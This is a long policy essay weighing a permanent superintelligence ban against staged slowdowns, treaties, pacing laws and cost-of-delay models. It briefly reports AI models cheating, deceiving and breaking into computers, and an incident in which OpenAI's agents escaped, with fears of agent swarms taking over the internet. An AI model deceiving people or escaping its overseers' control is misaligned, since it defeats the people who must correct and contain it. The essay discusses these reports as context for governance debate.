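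Congress could also repeal a "permanent" ban, because no Congress can bind the next one. A later majority would need only the president's signature. The practical difference between the two designs is that an authority could permit superintelligence without a vote under Aguirre's wording, while under the bill it would remain illegal until Congress acted.

Some of the bill's supporters seem to want the ban for reasons that could change. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in catastrophe and called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.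 Neither statement implies that people should never build superintelligence. Both men appear to accept a permanent law as the best available way to get a long halt.

### The bill's prospects

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, and it has not come to a vote. The week they introduced it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Some groups that share the sponsors' concern also withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the two lawmakers with taking superintelligence seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry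 gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it will tolerate.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It was the second AI measure of the year in which Sanders sought a halt, after the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. Casar has since said that his priority for the next Congress is a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement.

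## Slowing development in stages instead of stopping it

Casar's planned bill targets recursive self-improvement, which some people inside the AI companies also want to slow. They share much of the ban advocates' fear, but they would keep building more capable AI at a slower pace and stop only if a test or an official judgement showed that the danger had become too great.

### The case for a trigger

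Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because people learn how AI goes wrong mainly from AI that is capable enough to go wrong. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat, deceive and break into computers. Amodei thinks that spending even one or two extra years on alignment before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

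Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which supports studying them more clearly than it supports training stronger ones. Researchers could keep studying them under a halt, since MIRI's treaty would let existing models keep running. Amodei's case for building stronger models also depends on some failures appearing only in those models. MIRI's researchers agree that some do, but expect the worst failures to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover. The dispute is therefore about whether there is a range of capability in which models are strong enough to show new problems but weak enough for people to survive them. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI fell within that range. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, which suggests that the range may be narrow.

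A second argument is that a trigger needs less political agreement than a halt. People who expect disaster can accept a trigger because they think it will be pulled soon, and so can people who think AI is safe and expect it never to be pulled. The Sanders and Casar bill has not come to a vote, whereas Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan within days, and a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to the first one in his plan. Some of that support may exist only because the measures place little burden on the companies.

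Finally, governments that already have the means to slow development can slow it further. A halt would require inspectors, chip records and legal powers, which all take years to set up. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. But an agency that can lengthen a delay can usually shorten it too, so the argument depends on how good the agency is.

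### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, outlined a treaty that would restrict AI development once a trigger was met. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) explained how it would work. The treaty would give the main role to AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced models.

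The institutes would first set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improved. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a figure, and the earlier proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone developing a model above the threshold would have to let the institutes test it at intervals during training, with at least partial access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and safety procedures, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used. If an institute judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the institute's government would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally also cover military models, and both the United States and China would have to join for it to be effective.

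The evidence for triggering a slowdown would come mostly from tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are weak. Small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A bad result is also hard to interpret. A model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology probably won't help anyone build a weapon, but one that can may still be of little use to a beginner. Luca Righetti, whose work they discuss, suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Such a trial could take months, and the developer would keep training in the meantime unless the rules forbade it.

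How strict the trigger is therefore depends on what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that states should impose a pause if the institutes determine that it does. If an institute were undecided, the first wording would stop the training run and the second would let it continue. The Observatory's 2024 outline was closer to the first. It suggested that companies could develop more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which it gave as the level society accepts from nuclear reactors. No developer could show that today, because expert estimates of the danger from AI run from almost nothing to near certainty. Applied strictly, the trigger would become a conditional ban on everything above the threshold.

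The second wording has a different problem. Tests that look inside a model may require security clearance, so an institute might only be able to run them on models from its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. An American institute would then judge American companies, and a Chinese one would judge Chinese companies. (In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five institutions that did similar work between them.) Each government would have a reason to hesitate before stopping its own leading company while its rival's kept going. If no institute acted, training would continue indefinitely, because the treaty has no upper limit that triggers a halt automatically. An earlier draft treaty by Tolga Bilge set one at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

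### Plan A and its timetable

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026, he and five colleagues published the group's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which presents the course they recommend instead as a history of the future. They believe that most AI policies look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds, and they wanted to test their own plan this way.

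In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. Instead they delay it by ten years. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, summarises the later steps:

- Between 2029 and 2031, the United States and China agree not to race and set up the deal. Inspectors track chips and monitor data centres. Companies may still run existing models, but governments restrict new frontier training.
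- In 2034, the countries adopt "mutually assured compute destruction". They place or build large data centres so that, if one side breaks the deal, the others can disable or destroy the chips before it can use them to race ahead.
- In 2035, development pauses at AI that performs at the level of top human experts, because the planners don't want to go straight on to superintelligence.
- In 2040, after more work on alignment, the world builds superintelligence.

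The deal also makes all AI research public. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, would forbid anyone to publish or teach the most dangerous research. Both proposals address the same problem, that better methods weaken any limit on computation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want to remove the incentive to race in secret. If every discovery is public, the leader gains little from it, dozens of companies can catch up, and governments know what a given number of chips can do. However, a hidden project could also use ten years of published improvements, and by the late 2030s it might need far fewer chips than the inspectors were looking for. Plan A relies on hidden projects remaining slower and weaker than the legal ones.

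Society would still change quickly during the slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a scenario where the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments in this scenario auction permits for new computing capacity and robots, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

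In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments start the slowdown once AI has disrupted enough jobs and strengthened cyberattacks enough to persuade them that the race is dangerous. No test result triggers it. The deal comes only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, so if superintelligence came a year earlier than forecast, the same decisions could be too late. Plan A acknowledges that the deal comes only just in time. It uses 2029 because a scenario needs a date, and says it would be better for governments to act sooner.

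A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it to private companies, because taking them over would be simpler and more popular than a treaty. Plan A depends on politicians being frightened enough to open their data centres to a rival, yet still willing to let dozens of companies keep operating.

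Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then negotiate either Plan A or "Plan S", an international shutdown. If China refused both, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Plan A ends with superintelligence built under the deal, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves the end of its halt open.

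### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Amodei also signed the letter.

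Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Their request did not include a rule for when to use those tools. In endorsing the letter, OpenAI said only that AI development may "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. Researchers could therefore sign whether they think that point has already passed or doubt it will ever come.

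The companies say they need help because they face what game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If its rival races, a company that slows down loses customers and staff. If its rival slows down, it can gain by speeding up. So each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with the risk they wanted to avoid. If each can check that the other has slowed down, neither has to fear doing it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the July incident made OpenAI pause its model training, and that Altman later said the world might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt. A serious enough scare can evidently make a company pause for a while, but no other company had to pause with OpenAI.

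In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, and to do so immediately instead of waiting for governments. It predicted that governments would be too slow. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products. Amodei also thinks some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

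Neither letter is binding, and development will go on as before unless people build the tools and decide to use them. The employees' letter is still useful to ban advocates as testimony, because its signers know the work and have a financial interest in continuing it.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. He followed it on 30 November with an outline for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it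 safely.

Under his law, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would check that safety measures work as described. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a defined administrative procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

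The most original part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, which would run without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon become possible and that any company would be reckless to try it.

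The waiting period works even if nobody has noticed any danger, which is an important advantage over a trigger. It starts whenever a company finishes a model of the specified kind. The agency could block a model only after officially finding that the risk is unacceptable. Without that finding, the company could go ahead as soon as the wait was over. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power to block models but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable with the present science of risk assessment.

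If reaching some dangerous level of AI took six more generations of models, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait and would lose only the extra speed that the new one could have given them. Lifland estimates that the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median results from an uncertain model, and they assume, in the rule's favor, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid waiting at all by releasing a series of modest upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

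Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days before applying a new frontier model to research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company keeps it up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. On Lifland's figures, that postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continued.

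Amodei and Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them, and thinks the work needs many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a speed limit in the United States alone could not provide enough time. Amodei wants coordination with China and praises a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline falls far short of an agreement to slow down.

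### Late triggers and abandoned promises

After Amodei's first essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wrote that the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

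Slowing AI development in stages helps only if the time between the first clear warning and disaster is longer than officials need to test a model, reach a decision and enforce it. Suppose they need three months, during which AI would make three months of progress at today's speed. If research ran ten times as fast, which Chan and colleagues consider possible within about a year and a half under some assumptions, AI would make two and a half years of progress at today's speed in those same three months. A trigger for slowing down that looks cautious today could then come far too late.

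Supporters of triggers can respond by setting them earlier, such as when a certain share of research is automated rather than at the first sign of a dangerous ability. They can also combine triggers with automatic delays, as Amodei does. Both help, but an earlier trigger leaves weaker evidence when someone has to act, and makes the plan more like a halt now. A government that had promised to act only on strong evidence would be under great pressure to wait for more.

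Companies have also removed their own triggers for pausing. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, but it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. One defence, based on the prisoner's dilemma, is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. That may be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it as it becomes harder to keep.

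The same weakness affects Anthropic's newer promises. The company can end its 14-day experiment when it likes. Amodei also writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing safe AI was possible, but he names no test that would change the company's mind and no outsider who could declare it failed.

He wants outsiders to check AI companies and a law that can force them to stop. The outside checks have begun. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and a month later METR published its finding that AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR published this even though it was unwelcome news for anyone hoping to show that the process was under control. METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have reached a danger threshold, but until Congress passes a law, only Anthropic can order the company to stop.

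### Would staged rules protect the leading companies?

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself under the guidance of the company that is winning. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In the essay, Amodei promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives Karpf some support because a slowdown that preserves every company's commercial position also preserves the leader's.

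Companies may also be more precise about the protection they want than about their duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. OpenAI specified preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws, far more fully than the danger thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would carry out assessments. Congress could then cancel state rules long before the federal system meant to replace them was in place.

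Amodei's November outline is better on this point. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed the law. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The waiting period might even hurt the leader most, because a follower whose model only matched the existing frontier might not have to wait. Audits and licensed tests are harder on small companies, which can less easily afford them, though compute thresholds would exempt most of these companies.

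This objection applies least to Plan A, because public research would let dozens of rivals catch up. It also applies to a full halt, because under MIRI's treaty, companies that already own powerful models could keep running them, while newcomers could not legally train their own to compete.

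## The costs of stopping, and whether the refusal rests on odds or on principle

Slowing AI development delays its benefits, and halting it delays them longer or forfeits them. How much that matters to ban advocates depends on why they object to superintelligence. Someone who objects because the odds are bad should reconsider if the odds improve or if waiting means giving up more than they thought, but someone who thinks nobody has the right to take such a gamble may still object in both cases.

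### Lives and growth forgone

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, responded to the Sanders and Casar bill on the day they announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He adds that China would keep developing AI, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger. Castro calls the benefits tangible and the worst risks speculative, but he is comparing the benefits of current AI with the risks of future AI, and the cures superintelligence might find are as speculative as the catastrophe it might cause.

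The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case, and he takes the danger seriously. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence with a chance *x* of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

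(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Many ban advocates would rather wait, so Bostrom also works out how long waiting is worthwhile. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some of the people it might have saved die in the meantime. In his basic model, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk is down to about 19% if it falls by a tenth each year, or about 3% if it falls by half each year.

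Few people would launch at a 19% risk, and that figure depends on an assumption that overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75% of people, because most people alive today have decades left. With the actual rate in the same formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, although that threshold would rise as today's population aged. If the risk starts at 20%, the correction lengthens the best delay from eight months to several years, but it doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching.

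Delay also harms some people much more than others. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose by taking the risk and less time to wait for it to fall. Most of today's 80-year-olds, for example, would die during a ten-year pause. Bostrom therefore thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor faster development.

Ban advocates can answer that a halt need not stop medical AI, since PauseAI and MIRI would both allow specialised forms of it. How much benefit this would preserve depends on whether specialised tools could do most of what superintelligence would do for medicine, which nobody knows.

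They can also object that Bostrom counts only people alive now. He acknowledges that very long delays that lower the risk of extinction can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations. In comments on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic wrote that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality. Another pointed out that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who have less time, and that he was working out one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth.

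Economists have included economic growth in the same kind of calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The highest chance worth accepting depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises.

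| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite income at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Many economists use values of γ above 1, and at 2 even infinite income justifies a risk of only about 7%. Longer lives make far more difference than higher income, because years of life are also what extinction would take away. Castro's points about productivity and household costs therefore support taking only a small risk, while his point about medicine could support a large one. Jones notes that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. For anyone who thinks extinction is worse, all the figures in the table would be lower.

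Some delay can be justified under these models. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to pauses, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is the best choice under certain assumptions. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American. In most of his scenarios, that justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on making AI safer, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. This argument supports spending on safety, and a halt is only one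 form that spending could take.

Halting technological progress has its own dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any risky technology exists, further progress can lower the total risk by producing remedies and making societies rich enough to pay for safety. A world that gave up superintelligence would still have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. However, the argument concerns technology as a whole, and a ban on superintelligence alone would let vaccines and most other technologies keep improving.

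### Power, and the jump when a pause ends

A ban gives power to whoever enforces it. Bostrom warns that the apparatus for enforcing a ban could move the world towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security would shift AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave no country where development could continue, so a pause that governments announced as brief might never end, because the people in charge could find a reason to extend it each time it was due to expire.

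Yudkowsky's ban would have no military exemption, which addresses one of these worries. Governments have controlled nuclear material for decades without the world becoming totalitarian, and large data centres are hard to hide. But under MIRI's proposed treaty, inspectors would track researchers' careers as well as count chips, and a government could misuse that power against people it disliked. Ban advocates' best reply is that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might have more power than any inspection agency.

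Bostrom also worries that a pause could create an "overhang". If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, whoever restarts training can use several years of accumulated progress at once. PauseAI's *Mitigating Pause Failures* quotes an estimate by the researcher Nora Belrose that better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Developers would then skip the weaker models they might have learned from.

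PauseAI's answer is to pause the relevant hardware progress too, which would reduce the overhang but make the ban broader and more expensive. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues instead that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field, so developers would still face shortages when it ended. This argument is less convincing for a halt like MIRI's, under which companies could keep selling access to existing models and would have a reason to keep buying chips. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* found that jumps caused by overhang were uncommon, with land speed records a partial exception. Few of the technologies it examined were stopped by law while their main ingredient kept getting cheaper, so this history is only weak evidence.

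Even a large jump might not raise the total risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. The paper assumes that a step is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. In the main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company has more computing power afterwards and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model is then in use for the extra year. But if fast steps are riskier than slow ones, as people who fear an overhang believe, even the early pause could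 raise the risk.

How researchers use the time matters much more. If the company moves its freed computing power into safety research during an early 12-month pause, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 75% to 15%. Bostrom would pause later, once developers have a system with AGI-level abilities to study but before they deploy it fully. A later start, around month nine, also works better in Gan's model if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful. So the disagreement about when to pause is largely about whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. The sizes of these effects are unreliable because Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's guesses.

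Growing computing power also makes a long pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop together while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of cheating to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need less than six, so the leading country would have less time to react and would have to monitor more closely. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Limiting the number of chips would remove the cause of the problem.

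### A break-even calculation

Suppose that *p* is the chance of extinction if governments do not halt AI development, and *r* is the chance if they do. The second number is above zero because the halt might fail, or because somebody might build a dangerous system after it ends. Enforcing the halt adds a chance *q* of nuclear war, and *L* is the loss from such a war as a share of the loss from extinction. On risk alone, the halt is the better choice if

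*p* − *r* > *q* × *L*.

For illustration, suppose a halt would remove four fifths of the extinction risk, but enforcing it would add a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills a fifth of humanity. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the halt is the better choice if *p* is above 2.5%.

The next step is to add the harm from delay to the right-hand side. The assumption most generous to opponents of a halt is that AI would have saved everyone who dies during it. Each year of the halt would then add the preventable deaths of about 0.75% of the people alive, which comes to 0.0375 for a five-year halt and 0.075 for a ten-year one.

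| *p* | Fall in extinction risk (*p* − *r*) | Risk alone (0.02) | Five-year halt (0.0575) | Ten-year halt (0.095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.792 | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | Halt | Halt | No halt |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | No halt | No halt | No halt |

At 0.99, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, the terms on the right-hand side matter little. The halt would be the better choice even if it made nuclear war certain. This reasoning underlies the passage in TIME where he ranks preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange. At 0.1, ignoring delay, the halt is better only if it raises the chance of war by less than 40%. For someone who thinks a nuclear war would be as bad as extinction, *L* is 1 and the limit drops to 8%.

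People who care about future generations will set *L* lower, because survivors could rebuild. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. For the same reason, they will put the harm of a ten-year delay close to zero, and at 0.1 the halt is then easily the better choice.

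The example also helps show where the disagreements lie. At 25%, the top of Amodei's range for the chance of a catastrophe, a halt would reduce the risk by 0.2, more than twice the cost of a ten-year halt, so the size of the danger can't be his main reason for rejecting one. His doubts about feasibility and his fear of authoritarian states concern *r*. Because he is confident in careful development, he compares a halt with an alternative that has a lower *p* than uncontrolled development. ITIF disputes both *p* and *r*, since Castro calls the worst risks speculative and expects China to continue. If an American halt removed only a tenth of the risk, it would not be worthwhile at a *p* of 0.1 even if delay had no cost, and a *p* of 0.99 would barely justify a ten-year halt.

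Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about the cost of delay and whose lives count. He compares launching now with never launching, which bears most directly on a permanent ban. If only people now alive matter and success would give them 1,400 years of life, a permanent ban is justified only when the chance of catastrophe, *p*, is above about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to their lives, the ban is justified when *p* is above one third. Someone could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that the odds are terrible and still support only a temporary halt.

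### Gambling without consent

All of this assumes that a good enough gamble is permissible. Some people object that nobody may gamble with everyone's lives without their consent, however good the odds. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably save them. Bostrom's comparison doesn't address this objection, because his patient chooses the surgery, whereas the rest of the world has not chosen what a few companies are building. When a commenter raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that analysing the odds can inform the decision no matter who should make it.

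The objection is strong against a private company that decides alone, but it is hard to turn into a rule for governments. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously. A halt also imposes a choice on people who did not consent to it, including the terminally ill, some of whom would accept the risk of continued development. Defenders of the rule can reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Most people accept that distinction, although it weakens as the number left unsaved grows.

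Moral absolutists think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. An absolutist about killing the innocent would refuse to kill one person to save a million. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, think such rules hold only until obeying them would be catastrophic. A threshold deontologist might oppose gambling on superintelligence to find cures, but accept the gamble if an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth and nothing else could stop it. Critics complain that any particular threshold is arbitrary, but so are many sensible limits, such as the voting age.

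Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises a deeper difficulty. Absolute rules forbid kinds of acts, but people often do not know whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In the paper's example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may intend to kill them, or he may be innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the absolutist can almost never act. If the absolutist may shoot when the chance of innocence is low enough, the rule can contradict itself when there is a second skier in a separate case. Each skier's chance of innocence may be just below the limit while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. The rule then permits each shot but forbids the pair.

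The same problem affects any limit on AI risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of letting each company run a 1% risk of catastrophe per month. Five companies that obeyed this rule for a year would together create a risk of about 45%, if their risks were independent. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that someone who believes in individual rights can consider each skier's claim separately, without adding up the risks. That reply helps less with AI, because every company endangers the same eight billion people, and each person's risk accumulates. A workable rule would have to limit the total risk, much as safety rules limit a worker's yearly radiation dose.

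A limit of zero risk would remove the need to weigh probabilities, but it would forbid far too much. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harming someone still violates their rights. If any chance did, no society could function, since even driving and flying put strangers at risk. A zero limit would also forbid Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes, because they add some risk of a nuclear war to which nobody consented. Anyone who accepts that risk to prevent a greater one is weighing odds, even if they state their position in absolute terms.

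### How people defend values they call absolute

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied people who refuse such weighing in *Protected Values* (1997). They asked participants about acts such as destroying natural forests and driving species to extinction. Participants could say that an act was acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or that it was unacceptable however great the benefits were. Those who gave the absolute answer tended to care less about how much damage the act did, to get angry at the idea of a trade-off, and to deny that one was needed.

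Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that merely considering a trade-off can cause outrage. In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), participants read about a hospital administrator. When he had to choose which of two sick boys would receive a liver transplant, participants thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. When he had to choose between saving one boy and spending $1 million on other hospital needs, they thought worse of him if he hesitated, even if he saved the boy. An economist who calculates an acceptable chance of extinction may get the same reaction, but that reaction would not show whether the calculation is wrong.

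In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested how people respond when someone offers to pay them to compromise. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person judged one hypothetical peace deal that gave up something many on their side held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some saw only this basic deal, while others saw it with an added material benefit, such as money, or with the other side also giving up something it held sacred.

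Nearly half of the settlers, just over half of the students and about four fifths of the refugees said their side should never compromise on the issue. Among these people, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced both. Participants who did not treat the issue as sacred did not react to the material offer this way. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) later found that a minority of Iranians reacted similarly to offers concerning their country's nuclear energy programme. That result is closer to the AI debate because it shows that people can come to treat even a recent technology policy as sacred.

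If some ban advocates hold their view in this way, promises of cures or a share of AI profits could harden their opposition. They might respond better if the heads of AI companies openly accepted that the public has a right to refuse superintelligence. But this is a guess from experiments on other subjects, which measured what people said about hypothetical deals. Absolute statements can also be less firm than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people relaxed their supposedly absolute values after thinking of counterexamples, or when the chance of harm was small enough.

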